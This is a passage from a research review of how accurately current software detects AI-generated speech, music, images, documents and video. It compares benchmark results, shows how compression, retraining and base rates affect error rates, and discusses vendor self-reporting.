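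MP3 compression had the opposite effect, raising the best detector's error rate from 26.7% to 48.4%, which is close to guessing. The researchers think compression removed fine high-frequency detail that the detector depended on. This is plausible, but the unequal processing affects this figure too. The genuine English clips come from LibriSpeech, whose audiobook recordings volunteers had originally published as MP3s, so compressing the fakes may also have made them more like the genuine clips. The test shows that an ordinary file conversion can hide fakes from this detector, but not how often the detector would be wrong if everything it checked were an MP3, as on many websites.

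### Telephone lines and internet calls

A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, which removes many of the high-frequency traces, and then compresses what remains. The 2021 ASVspoof test used the same synthesisers as the 2019 test but sent the speech through telephone and internet connections, so comparing the two shows roughly how much transmission impairs detection. AASIST's error rate rises from 0.8% on the 2019 test to 11.5% on the 2021 test, and Teffic-Audio's rises from 0.2% to 2.0%.

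Simpler detectors lose more accuracy when speech is compressed. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) trained a small classifier on 36 hand-designed features, and its error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% on speech compressed with codecs it was not trained for. A second classifier used only four of those features, all describing the lowest resonance of the speaker's vocal tract. Its error rate rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but it was barely more accurate than the first on the compressed speech, so its greater stability had little practical value.

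Retraining works better. *SONAR*, a 2025 paper about another detector, notes that further training on speech with the same narrow range of frequencies restores most of the lost accuracy. The paper also found that the detector ranked clips in nearly the same order after they had passed through a neural codec.

Call software is more complicated than a telephone line because it also suppresses noise, cancels echoes and fills in lost data. Its makers don't publish exactly how it does this, so Xue and colleagues played real and synthetic speech into one computer, sent it through seven services, including Zoom, WeChat and Telegram, and recorded it on another. A detector trained on the clean originals had an error rate of 5.4% on clean test clips and 13.8% on clips that had been through a call. Because the real speech went through the same services, this test avoids the flaw in VoxENES.

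Training on speech recorded from calls reduced the error on calls to 8.4%. Training the detector to produce similar internal descriptions of each phoneme (a basic speech sound, such as the "sh" in "ship") before and after the call reduced the error further, to 6.8%. Call software preserves phonemes fairly well because listeners need them to understand the words, but it often alters the fine detail that contains most traces of synthesis.

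More detectors may have to rely on such features in future. Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, expect the spectral traces to fade as vocoders improve. They recommend looking at what synthesisers still handle poorly, such as consistent regional accents and the way a speaker lengthens the end of a phrase.

Neural codecs pose a separate problem because ordinary calls can use them. Google's Lyra, for instance, compresses speech for slow connections with the same kind of technology that many synthesisers use to produce it. As *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out, hardly anyone has tested how detectors classify genuine speech that has been through such a codec. A detector that treats codec traces as evidence of synthesis could label a real caller's speech as synthetic.

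*Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that at low data rates, two popular codecs, DAC and EnCodec, mainly made genuine speech harder to recognise as genuine. The researchers retrained DAC to preserve the evidence that a detector needs, which cut the error rate by up to 49.8 percentage points at 0.5 kilobits per second. With the original codec, the detector must therefore have been guessing. But this is an extreme case, because an old GSM mobile call used 13 kilobits per second.

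There is less evidence on background music. Lin and colleagues mixed music into some of the clips used to train Teffic-Audio, but they did not separately measure its accuracy on speech over music. Accuracy on voices in social media videos with soundtracks could be lower than the headline scores.

### What the commercial leaderboards suggest

The evidence for commercial detectors on recent voices comes largely from the companies that sell them. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (Selvarajan, Verma and Singh, 2026) describes a leaderboard run by another company, Podonos. It has 4,524 short English clips, half real and half from about 25 synthesisers, and Podonos keeps the labels secret. Neural Defend's two detectors came top in October 2026 with three errors each. Thirteen of the 28 systems were at least 95% accurate. Nine of the 11 that anyone can download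 scored between 48% and 63%, and guessing would score 50%.

The gap between commercial and free detectors fits the other evidence about outdated training data, but the top scores should be treated with caution. Vendors ran most of the commercial detectors themselves and submitted the answers, and they can see their results before deciding whether to publish them. Podonos ran three of the products itself and found them 98%, 84% and 71% accurate. The least accurate of the three, from Reality Defender, wrongly flagged 54% of the genuine clips it accepted. The genuine speech also comes from well-known public collections, so a detector trained on them might recognise those recordings but be worse at recognising real speech in general.

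A commercial product is not guaranteed to work well. Buyers would need to test it on recordings from their own customers and phone system. Podonos has made telephone versions of its clips, but it had not published results for them as of the October release.

### Checking a call while it is happening

Some software is already fast enough to check a live call. The Podonos clips last 4.8 seconds on average, and when Podonos measured Resemble AI's detector, it took 1.2 seconds per clip, including the time to send the data. Reality Defender's took 5.7 seconds, so it would fall behind the conversation. Several vendors report times of less than a tenth of a second on their own hardware.

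Accuracy during a live call is less certain. Xue and colleagues tested clips they had recorded from calls and cut up afterwards, and most detectors are likewise designed for finished files. During a call, the software can only analyze what the caller has said so far, which may be very little. Reality Defender's product rejected every clip shorter than 1.5 seconds.

Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. A detector that checks a ten-minute call every five seconds makes 120 decisions. With a false positive rate of 1% per decision, and if the errors were independent, about 70% of genuine calls would trigger at least one alarm. In practice the errors would cluster, because an unusual voice or a bad line would cause many errors in the same call, but a bank would still need to combine the scores over time instead of acting on each one.

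A detector's flags are less reliable when fakes are rare. Suppose one call in a thousand uses a cloned voice, and a detector makes one decision per call. If it matched Teffic-Audio's error rate, wrongly flagging 1.454% of real voices and missing 1.454% of cloned ones, only about 6% of the calls it flagged would be fake. That could justify asking an extra security question, but not refusing a customer.

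### Generated music

Music detectors look for many of the same traces as speech detectors, because music generators also use vocoders and neural codecs. They can also use additional clues, such as chord changes, meaningless sung words, and piano passages with more than ten notes at once. In practice, most learn from spectrograms of labelled tracks.

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) independently tested 11 detectors using a collection of about 361,000 tracks, including human music, the output of ten generators such as Suno and Udio, and altered versions. The researchers trained nine of the detectors on part of the collection and bought access to the other two, which are commercial products. The best detectors had balanced accuracies above 99% when the test tracks came from the same sources as the training tracks. Several of them also stayed above 95% on many of the generators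 when the researchers left one generator at a time out of training.

Most of the nine detectors wrongly flagged more than 40% of 8,672 human-made tracks as AI-generated. People had uploaded these tracks to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before any of the generators existed. The detectors had presumably learned what the human tracks in their training data sounded like, including the effects of recording and compression, and flagged tracks that sounded different.

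The table compares four of the detectors. AST and ResNet18 analyse spectrograms, M5 takes the raw waveform, and researchers at the streaming service Deezer published the method in the last row.

| Detector | Pre-2010 human tracks wrongly flagged | AI tracks missed after MP3 compression | AI tracks missed after pitch or tempo change | AI remixes of human tracks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | over 40% | 0.9% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
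| AST | 20.2% | 24.9% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| M5 | 24.2% | 15.2% | 26.2% | 20.1% |
| Deezer's method | 5.6% | 12.3% | 93.6% | 36.8% |

ResNet18 performs very well except on unfamiliar human music. Deezer's method has the fewest false alarms, but it relies on regularly spaced peaks that a generator leaves at particular frequencies. Changing the pitch or speed moves those peaks, and the method then misses nearly all AI-generated music. A fraudster can make these changes with a free audio editor. Resampling can also cause problems, according to earlier work on Suno and Udio tracks cited in *Distinguishing AI-Generated Music from Edited Audio as a Hard-Negative Robustness Task* (2026).

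The two commercial products did worse than the best research models. Ircam Amplify detected 71% of AI tracks and was almost always right when it flagged one, but after MP3 compression it missed 64% of AI tracks. Resemble AI's product wrongly flagged 71% of human tracks. It is mainly built to detect fake speech, and does that well, so accuracy on speech evidently doesn't carry over to songs.

Deezer already uses detection software at a large scale. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a Deezer announcement, reports that the company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. From January 2025 to August 2026, the software flagged over 42 million tracks, which Deezer keeps out of its recommendations. Deezer also labels AI albums and plans to let listeners remove AI music from their search results by the end of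 2026. The software detects music from Suno, Udio and other popular generators, and Deezer says it can add similar ones if it has examples of their output.

These counts come from the detector itself, so they are only as accurate as it is. Deezer (2026) has licensed the technology to other companies since January and reports successful tests with Sacem, a French organisation that collects royalties for songwriters. Liu and colleagues tested a version that they trained themselves, using a method that is part of Deezer's system, and the company's own software may well perform better.

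Even the weaker version's AI labels would be mostly correct on Deezer, because AI tracks are so common there. Suppose Deezer receives 80,000 human tracks and 90,000 AI tracks in a day. A false positive rate of 5.6% would mislabel about 4,500 human tracks as AI. If the detector caught nearly all the AI tracks, about 95% of its AI labels would be right, compared with 6% in the bank example. But the 4,500 mislabeled tracks would be removed from recommendations, and their musicians would need some way to appeal.

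## How reliably can software detect generated images?

Software trained on recent generators can distinguish fully generated images from genuine ones almost perfectly if the file has not been degraded. Most free detectors do far worse on images from the newest commercial generators, and partly edited photographs and fake documents are even harder to detect.

### What image detectors look for

Many image generators build a small, compressed version of a picture and enlarge it at the end. This upsampling leaves a faint repeating pattern, as it does in synthetic speech. The pattern can produce peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, which measures how much coarse and fine detail the picture contains. Some detectors look for the pattern directly in the relations between neighbouring pixels.

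A detector's accuracy can depend on whether an image came from the type of generator it was trained on. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) reports that detectors trained on images from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models, usually did well on other GANs but much worse on diffusion models. Detectors trained on images from diffusion models had the opposite problem.

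Reconstruction methods test how easily a generator could have produced an image. One method, DIRE, turns the image into noise, has a diffusion model rebuild it, and measures the difference from the original. A version that needs less computation uses only the autoencoder, the part of many diffusion models that compresses images and expands them again. Passing a generated image through the autoencoder barely changes it, because the image was already produced by the expansion step, while a real photograph changes more.

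*Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) found that, at a 5% false positive rate, this method caught 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, an open generator. But the method needs the generator's exact autoencoder, and with a nearly identical version it caught only 7% to 42%. Companies that keep their generators private don't usually publish the autoencoders, so outsiders often can't use this method on images from commercial generators.

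Most of the strongest recent detectors put a small classifier on top of a large general-purpose vision model, much as speech detectors do with XLS-R. Two such vision models are CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv3, which was trained on unlabelled images. Their training data covers a wide range of images, so the classifier depends less on the quirks of one generator.

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can look for faults that a person might notice, such as garbled writing or an impossible shadow, and explain their verdicts. The evidence for this approach is weaker for images than for text. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that two multimodal detectors, FakeVLM and SIDA, were 49% and 74% accurate on images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. FakeVLM did no better than guessing even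 on images from early versions of Stable Diffusion. Both are specialised research models, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the best general-purpose models of late 2026 would do.

### Free detectors on 291 generators

*How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 free, off-the-shelf detection methods, some in several trained versions, for a total of 23 detectors. It used samples from 12 datasets, which together contain 2.6 million images from 291 generators, and applied the same threshold of 0.5 to every detector. The best detector, Community-Forensics, had an average accuracy of 75.0%, and the worst, a version of CNNSpot, averaged 37.5%.

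No detector worked everywhere, as these four show:

| Detector | GenImage (8 older generators) | GPT-4o images | Nano Banana images | MNW (46 generators) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community-Forensics | 95% | 50% | 60% | 68% |
| SAFE | 95% | 100% | 55% | 3% |
| DRCT (one of four versions) | 68% | 94% | 52% | 98% |
| CNNSpot | 58% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The detectors' ranking also changed from one dataset to the next, so a detector chosen because it did best on one dataset could be among the worst on another. The median correlation between two datasets' rankings was 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order, and some pairs of rankings were essentially unrelated.

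Some of these accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the samples behind them probably contained only synthetic images. Ren and colleagues describe their samples as balanced between genuine and synthetic images, but three detectors scored 0% on the GPT-4o images. In a balanced sample, those detectors would have had to get every genuine image wrong too. If a sample contained only synthetic images, a detector could score 100% by flagging everything. DRCT may owe part of its 98% on MNW to flagging too readily, since it scored between 52% and 68% on six other datasets. CNNSpot's 37.5% probably means that it passes most images as genuine, not that it does worse than guessing.

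In tests by Ren and colleagues, Community-Forensics scored 40% on its own project's test set, although its developers had reported 89% on their own evaluation. Ren and colleagues don't explain the difference, which could come from how they prepared the images. Ren, the lead author, also works at Scam.ai, which develops deepfake detection and would benefit if free alternatives looked poor.

The decline on newer generators is too large for these problems to explain easily. On average, the detectors were 87% accurate on ProGAN, a GAN from 2017, 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 24% on Midjourney v7 and 18% on Adobe's Firefly v4. A better threshold would recover some of the loss, because several detectors ranked images well (an AUC above 0.8) but were less than 50% accurate at a threshold of 0.5. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) proposes adjusting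 detectors after training for this reason. But as with text, many users lack suitable data for setting the threshold.

### Why the training data matters so much

Ren and colleagues conclude that a detector's training data matters more than its design. Their best evidence is that detectors with the same design but different training images could differ in accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points on the same dataset. A classifier learns whichever differences most easily separate its genuine and synthetic training images. If all the synthetic images come from one generator, those differences may be that generator's upsampling pattern, in which case images from a generator with a different pattern will pass as genuine.

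*SciFigDetect* (2026) demonstrates the effect with scientific figures made by two commercial generators. The best off-the-shelf detector was 53.7% accurate, barely above guessing. After training on figures from both generators, the best detector reached 95.6%, which shows that the figures contained enough evidence for detection but the off-the-shelf detectors had not learned to use it.

Training a detector on images from many generators helps when nobody knows which one a forger will use. Community-Forensics was trained on 2.7 million images from 4,803 generators, according to *Can We Build a Monolithic Model for Fake Image Detection?* (2026), and that variety is probably the main reason it came first.

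### Shortcuts in the benchmarks

A detector can also learn differences that have nothing to do with AI. In GenImage, one of the most popular benchmarks, the genuine photographs are JPEG files and the synthetic images are PNGs. JPEG compression leaves faint edges between blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a detector can score highly by flagging every image that lacks them. Outside the benchmark, it would pass a fake saved as a JPEG and flag a genuine picture that had never been compressed that way. Researchers call this shortcut learning, and it is the same problem as the telltale silences in the ASVspoof recordings.

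Ren and colleagues tested three versions of the AIDE detector on GPT-4o's images. The version trained only on ProGAN images scored 98%, while the two trained on more recent generators scored about 50%. ProGAN and GPT-4o have little in common as generators, so the successful version may have relied on a shortcut, such as the file format or some other incidental feature.

Collecting images from the web doesn't remove the problem. Chameleon, a benchmark of images that circulated online, is supposed to be especially hard. *DetectZoo* (2026) reran 15 image detectors and found that many did little better than chance on it. But Pandey noticed that every genuine image in Chameleon is exactly 500 pixels wide, compared with only one of the 11,170 synthetic images, so a program that measured only width would classify almost every image correctly. The low scores are still a reason to doubt existing detectors,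 but a high score on Chameleon proves little unless the researchers have equalised the image sizes.

Even careful corrections to a benchmark can change which detector performs better. In another benchmark, Synthbuster, the genuine photographs are much larger than the synthetic images, so Pandey tried both shrinking and cropping the photographs to match. Pandey's detector caught 4.4 percentage points more fakes than a rival when the photographs were shrunk, but 9.7 points fewer when they were cropped.

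### A detector that keeps retraining

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, argue that any detector with fixed training data will soon be out of date. Both work for BitMind, which sells a detector called BitMind Forensics (BMF). In an open competition, some participants earn rewards for synthetic images that fool the current detectors, and others for submitting better detectors. BitMind builds BMF from the winning designs and the new images.

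A version of BMF from April 2026 had an AUC of 0.915 on 1,975 images from Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of content that circulated on social media in 2024. The best free detector had scored 0.56 on this set and the best commercial one 0.90, which is too close to BMF's score to show that either is better. At a false positive rate of 1%, BMF detected 58% of the synthetic images. On a platform where one image in a hundred is synthetic, only about 37% of the images it flagged at this setting would be synthetic.

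BitMind ran this evaluation on its own product, and the test images were about two years old. BMF was trained on images from much newer generators, so the result doesn't show that it can detect images from the latest ones. Its training data also includes material continually collected from the web. Miyachi and Uys checked several other benchmarks for overlap with that data but report no such check for these images. They also acknowledge that an independent audit of public detection tools, including BMF, found that the tools missed many fakes in practice.

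Two further tests used newer images. On 25,099 images from recent generators and matching genuine ones, AUC rose from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.902 for the April 2026 version. The later version was trained on those generators, so the gain shows how much retraining helps after a new generator appears. The April version also flagged 92.3% of 16,068 synthetic images that participants made in late June and early July, more than two months after BitMind froze that version. That set had no genuine images, so the test could not measure a false positive rate.

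Retrained detectors can also be weaker on some generators. In a test with 21 generators, BMF had an AUC of at least 0.999 on 18 of them but only 0.856 on Hourglass, which creates pixels directly without an autoencoder. Miyachi and Uys suspect that BMF relies partly on traces left by autoencoders, although it did well on some other generators that lack one.

### An open challenge and the newest generators

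The strongest results come from a competition whose organisers tried to rule out shortcuts. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 108,750 genuine images and 185,750 synthetic ones from 42 generators, including Google's Nano Banana 2. The organisers generated the synthetic images from descriptions of genuine ones and matched the two groups in size, shape and JPEG compression. They applied one to five distortions, such as blur, noise or recompression, to half the test images, both genuine and synthetic.

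The winning team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, had an average AUC of 0.997 on the clean images and 0.972 on the distorted ones. The ninth-placed team had 0.995 on the clean images but only 0.834 on the distorted ones, so results on clean images did little to show which detectors were best.

The winners combined six DINOv3 models and trained them on millions of images with increasingly severe distortions. Their training data included output from commercial tools such as GPT-Image and Nano Banana Pro, so this was not a strict cross-generator test. The second-placed system was almost as accurate and processed 2.2 images a second on one data-centre chip. At an assumed $3 an hour for the chip, running it costs about 0.04 cents an image, excluding training, which is far less than the 1.5 cents that AI or Not charges.

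Less heavily trained detectors still struggle with the newest generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* retrained five detectors without any images from the generators used in the test. They were 68% to 76% accurate on GPT-Image-2, although the best of them had reached 99.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The off-the-shelf detectors scored 49% to 75%.

In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop in accuracy with four other detectors. The detectors were 91% to 98% accurate on two older benchmarks, but only 57% to 83% accurate on images from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. One wrongly flagged 80.6% of genuine natural images as generated. However, the researchers had shrunk every image to 320 by 320 pixels and added compression and slight blur, so the new generators account for only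 part of the drop.

### Compression, resizing and screenshots

Most images lose detail before anyone checks them. A messaging service may shrink and recompress a picture, and a screenshot replaces the original file with a new one. Both can remove the fine traces that many detectors need. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a combination of five detectors got 106 of 2,000 images wrong. Those images were typically more compressed than the rest, so the paper predicts worse results on screenshots.

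Pandey's detector, which relies on autoencoder traces, caught 19 to 27 percentage points fewer fakes after a mild blur or a single resize and JPEG re-save. A competing detector that relied more on the picture's general content lost at most 8 points. Resizing can also make a detector flag genuine images as generated. *Look Closer* (2026) gives two examples in which shrinking a genuine image raised its synthetic score, from 0.10 to 0.58 and from 0.41 to 0.92, though the detector was an old design trained only on ProGAN.

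Newer detectors can cope with ordinary social media compression. On genuine and synthetic images from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, the detector BMF had AUCs of at least 0.997. Its balanced accuracy was lowest, at 90.9%, on the Facebook images, which were heavily recompressed. Severe shrinking did more harm than compression. On face swaps, BMF's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.855 after JPEG compression and to 0.799 when the images were reduced to 128 pixels.

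Generators can also make images that look like screenshots. *TextRich* (2026) reports a recall of 61% and a precision of 99% on app and web interfaces made by GPT-Image-2. Even these figures may be too high, because the generated images were PNGs and some of the genuine screenshots were JPEGs.

It is less clear whether overlaid text makes detection harder. Zhang and colleagues' collection includes posters, news pages and social media posts that combine pictures with writing. For GPT Image 2, two of the four detectors were more accurate on these images than on natural images, and the other two were less accurate.

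### Partly edited photographs

Detectors often combine evidence from the whole picture, so the genuine part of an edited photograph can outweigh a small synthetic area. In one benchmark, BMF at its normal threshold caught every image from DALL-E 3 and FLUX but only 41% to 53% of images altered with four inpainting tools, which fill in a selected area. Its AUC on those tools was still at least 0.98, which means that edited images usually scored higher than genuine ones, but many scored too low to be flagged. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more genuine images.

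Detectors trained on a narrow range of images do worse. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), a detector trained on ProGAN images was 100% accurate on ProGAN and 50.7% accurate on face swaps.

Some AI editors have the opposite effect because they pass the entire photograph through an autoencoder, even if the user asks for only a small change. Pandey trained a detector on genuine photographs and copies passed through an autoencoder, and it flagged 98% of such copies although the scenes were unchanged. As with AI-polished essays, a flag can be technically correct without showing that anyone meant to deceive.

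### Receipts and other documents

Generated images of documents are harder to detect than generated versions of ordinary photographs, even when the same models make both. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had the same models regenerate 545 photographs of documents, including receipts, tickets and book pages, and 545 ordinary photographs. They then tested six off-the-shelf detectors at a false positive rate of 5%. The best one detected 73% of the generated ordinary images but only 59% of the generated documents.

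Much of a document is blank paper, which gives a detector little evidence. Fu and colleagues found more evidence in areas dense with text, where the generator has to draw many sharp edges. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, so they can miss the most useful part of the page. The best detector also caught fewer documents when FLUX, one of the generators, altered them only lightly (23%) than when it regenerated them almost completely (58%).

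Training a detector on documents helps it identify fake ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on half of their collection and tested it on the rest. It caught 81% of the documents, tables and web pages that GPT Image 2 had made or altered, and its overall accuracy of 88% implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the genuine ones. If one receipt in a hundred were fake, only about 14% of the receipts it flagged would be fake, so an accounts department would need to check with the merchant before accusing anyone. The collection includes receipts with only a few altered details, but the researchers don't report separate results for these. In one example, a multimodal model classified a partly edited image as genuine.

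## How reliably can software detect generated video?

Software can detect many fully generated clips if it was trained on similar ones and the file is close to the original. Most detectors that researchers have tested were trained on older material, often face swaps, and do little better than guessing on clips from current generators. Better detectors can also miss a clip that has been reposted many times.

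### What video detectors look for

Frame-by-frame detectors run an image detector on a sample of a video's frames, often between 8 and 32, and combine the scores, usually by averaging. They can find the same traces as in still images, such as upsampling patterns, but they miss faults that are visible only when frames are compared, such as a scar that drifts across a cheek.

Motion detectors compare frames with one another. Some learn from labelled clips how faces and objects normally move. D3 needs no training of its own. It uses an existing vision model to turn each frame into a list of numbers, then measures how much the rate of change in those numbers varies from frame to frame.

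If a clip has sound, software can also check whether the lips match the speech. Lips should close for a "p" or an "m", for example, and a lip-sync tool may get the timing slightly wrong. *SAVe* (2026) combines this kind of check with a search for visual flaws. The check doesn't work when the speaker is off screen, and it can miss voice conversion, which keeps the timing of the original words. Generators that produce picture and sound together may leave fewer mismatches.

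### Face swaps and fully generated scenes

Detectors built for face swaps and lip-syncs usually crop the video to the face and look for a blending seam, a change in sharpness or a flickering mouth. They can miss fully generated scenes, which have no blending seam. Because most of the frame in a face swap is genuine, a detector built for generated scenes can also miss it.

*FakeI2V-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by running eight video detectors, four built for faces and four for general scenes, on 97,548 videos from four public datasets. The table gives the AUCs of two detectors of each type.

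| Detector | Built for | Celeb-DF v2 (faces) | DFD (faces) | GenVidBench (general) | GenVideo (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTCN | Faces | 0.889 | 0.953 | 0.713 | 0.644 |
| AltFreezing | Faces | 0.921 | 0.775 | 0.725 | 0.531 |
| DeMamba | General scenes | 0.544 | 0.518 | 0.887 | 0.937 |
| D3 | General scenes | 0.490 | 0.527 | 0.835 | 0.944 |

On faces, DeMamba and D3 do about as well as guessing. (DeMamba's 0.937 also overstates how well it works, because its developers built the GenVideo dataset.) A newsroom that doesn't know what kind of fake to expect would have to run both types of detector and accept false alarms from both.

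Although it ignored motion, the best of 12 image detectors did about as well in this test as FTCN, the best video detector. Applied to individual frames, it had an average AUC of 0.802, compared with 0.800 for FTCN. The comparison slightly favours the image detectors, since the researchers used whichever way of combining frame scores suited each one best. As with images, the training material mattered more than the detector's design. After further training on video frames, and with a second classifier to combine the scores, 11 of the 12 image detectors beat FTCN, and the best averaged 0.938. One of them, CNNDet, rose from 0.513 to 0.901 on DFD.

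### Nine detectors on DF26

Shykula and colleagues built DF26 to test detectors on speakers who are entirely synthetic. The set has 271 genuine clips and 2,420 generated ones of people giving studio interviews, making official statements or talking to camera. Three open generators (Wan 2.2, HunyuanVideo 1.5 and LTX 2.3) made clips both from text and from the first frame of a genuine clip. Four commercial generators (Grok Imagine 1.0, Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6) worked from text only and were not used for official statements.

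All nine detectors were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. The table compares their AUCs on Celeb-DF++, a newer collection of face swaps and talking faces, and on DF26.

| Detector | Method | Celeb-DF++ | DF26 | Worst generator in DF26 | Best generator in DF26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | Motion | 0.943 | 0.498 | 0.205 (Grok) | 0.765 (Hunyuan, text) |
| PwTF-DVD | Motion | 0.923 | 0.631 | 0.267 (Veo) | 0.929 (Wan 2.2, text) |
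| GenD-PE | Frames | 0.899 | 0.697 | 0.586 (Wan 2.2, text) | 0.883 (Wan 2.6) |
| GenD-CLIP | Frames | 0.852 | 0.542 | 0.355 (Wan 2.2, text) | 0.739 (Hunyuan, text) |
| GenD-DINO | Frames | 0.826 | 0.547 | 0.347 (Wan 2.2, text) | 0.766 (Wan 2.6) |
| DFD-HR | Frames | 0.816 | 0.635 | 0.439 (Grok) | 0.845 (Hunyuan, text) |
| FSFM | Frames | 0.796 | 0.526 | 0.363 (Grok) | 0.754 (Hunyuan, text) |
| Effort | Frames | 0.787 | 0.440 | 0.136 (Grok) | 0.688 (Hunyuan, text) |
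| ForAda | Frames | 0.756 | 0.566 | 0.389 (Grok) | 0.780 (Hunyuan, text) |

The overall scores are close to chance, but many of the scores for single generators are not. Effort's score of 0.136 on Grok Imagine means it rated the real clip as more likely to be fake than the generated one in 86% of pairs. Grok's clips must therefore differ from real footage in some consistent way, which the detector mistakes for a sign of real video. Effort may have learned from old face swaps that blemishes indicate a fake, and Grok's clips may have fewer blemishes than real video.

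Shykula and colleagues also report that the two motion detectors did much worse on commercial generators than on open ones. PwTF-DVD's AUC was 0.483 on commercial clips and 0.705 on open ones, but the commercial clips include no official statements, the easiest setting for that detector. GenD-PE, the best detector overall, averaged slightly higher on commercial generators (0.756) than on open ones (0.709), so it isn't clear that commercial video is harder to detect in general.

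### What retraining changes

The researchers then retrained GenD-PE without FaceForensics++, using only DF26's 71 genuine official statements and clips that a single open generator had made from their first frames. They tested the retrained model on the interviews and the clips of people talking to camera.

| Training data | Grok Imagine 1.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan 2.6 | Kling 3.0 | Average, all generators |
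|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 0.665 | 0.766 | 0.883 | 0.710 | 0.760 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.968 | 0.956 | 0.931 | 0.699 | 0.823 |
| Wan 2.2 | 0.885 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 0.766 |
| LTX 2.3 | 0.747 | 0.730 | 0.743 | 0.655 | 0.723 |

When trained on clips from HunyuanVideo, the detector had an AUC of at least 0.931 on three commercial generators that were not in its training data. The near-chance scores in the main test therefore come largely from outdated training and are poor evidence that current video is undetectable.

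But retraining did not improve detection for every generator. Kling's videos remained as hard to detect as before, training on Wan 2.2 barely changed the average score, and training on LTX lowered it. The LTX version even did worse than the original on LTX's own image-to-video clips (0.785 compared with 0.865). With so few training clips, some of the differences between the three versions may be due to chance. A developer would want far more training material from many generators, as the best image detectors have.

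### Asking a chatbot

Multimodal language models that accept video can also judge whether a clip is generated. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them without special training. Its benchmark has 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events, and 16,056 synthetic clips that nine generators made from the first frames of the real ones. The benchmark is hard for conventional detectors, seven of which had average AUCs between 0.439 and 0.573, depending on the generator.

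Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the ten chatbots, with a balanced accuracy of 63.4% when asked for a plain verdict. It caught just over half the synthetic clips, so at that accuracy it must also have flagged about a quarter of the genuine ones. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 74.5% on clips from LTX to 54.3% on clips from Seedance 2.0. The researchers also asked it to score five aspects of each clip, but all five scores were identical in 55% of its complete answers, so the breakdown often did not help explain its judgment.

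GPT-5.5 labeled almost every clip real. It flagged 3% to 4% of the synthetic clips and passed more than 99% of the genuine ones. When the researchers asked for a rating, however, its AUC was 0.621, so its ratings separated synthetic from genuine clips somewhat better than its verdicts did. Small models gave inconsistent results. One version of Qwen3.5 went from catching 20% of the synthetic clips to 98% when the researchers changed the wording of the request and the format of the answer.

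Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 now have successors, and newer models have been much better at detecting generated text. For video, *VideoVeritas* (2026) reports that average recall on its collection of generated clips rose from 63.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 86.3% with Gemini 3 Pro. Recall doesn't count real videos wrongly flagged as generated, so the increase doesn't prove better judgment.

Specialized training helped less than it seemed to. Skyra-RL, a multimodal model trained to detect generated video, had a balanced accuracy of 69.5% on the crisis clips. It receives 16 frames, each with a timestamp. When Liang and colleagues made Wan 2.2 clips with their length fixed at about five seconds, the model's recall rose from 38.2% to 97.7%. When they replaced the timestamps with frame numbers without changing the pictures, its balanced accuracy on the benchmark fell to 54.9%. The model evidently relied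 on the timestamps, probably because ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with one of the two labels, real or generated, in its training data.

Starting from a real image also makes a generated clip harder for specially trained models to detect. The researchers used Wan 2.2 to generate the same 1,830 scenes in three ways. Average recall across five setups of the specially trained models was 70.5% for clips made from text alone, 42.7% for clips made from text and a real first frame, and 28.3% for clips made from text and real first and last frames. Someone who animates a real news photograph is therefore more likely to evade these models than someone who starts from a description. The conventional detectors' recall did not decline steadily in this way.

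### Reposted clips and imperfect cameras

Platforms compress a video every time someone uploads it. In *Reality Perception Gap*, Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured this compression on six platforms, including WhatsApp, TikTok and X, then applied the same settings to 10,000 videos, between one and 20 times each. About 70% of the videos were generated or edited with AI, mostly using recent open models.

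WaveRep caught 14.1% of the fakes at a false positive rate of 1%, the most of the 18 detectors. If one clip in a hundred on a platform were fake, about one in eight of WaveRep's flags would be correct. D3 had the highest AUC, 0.693, but at the same false positive rate it caught 1.3% of the fakes, about as many as random guessing would catch.

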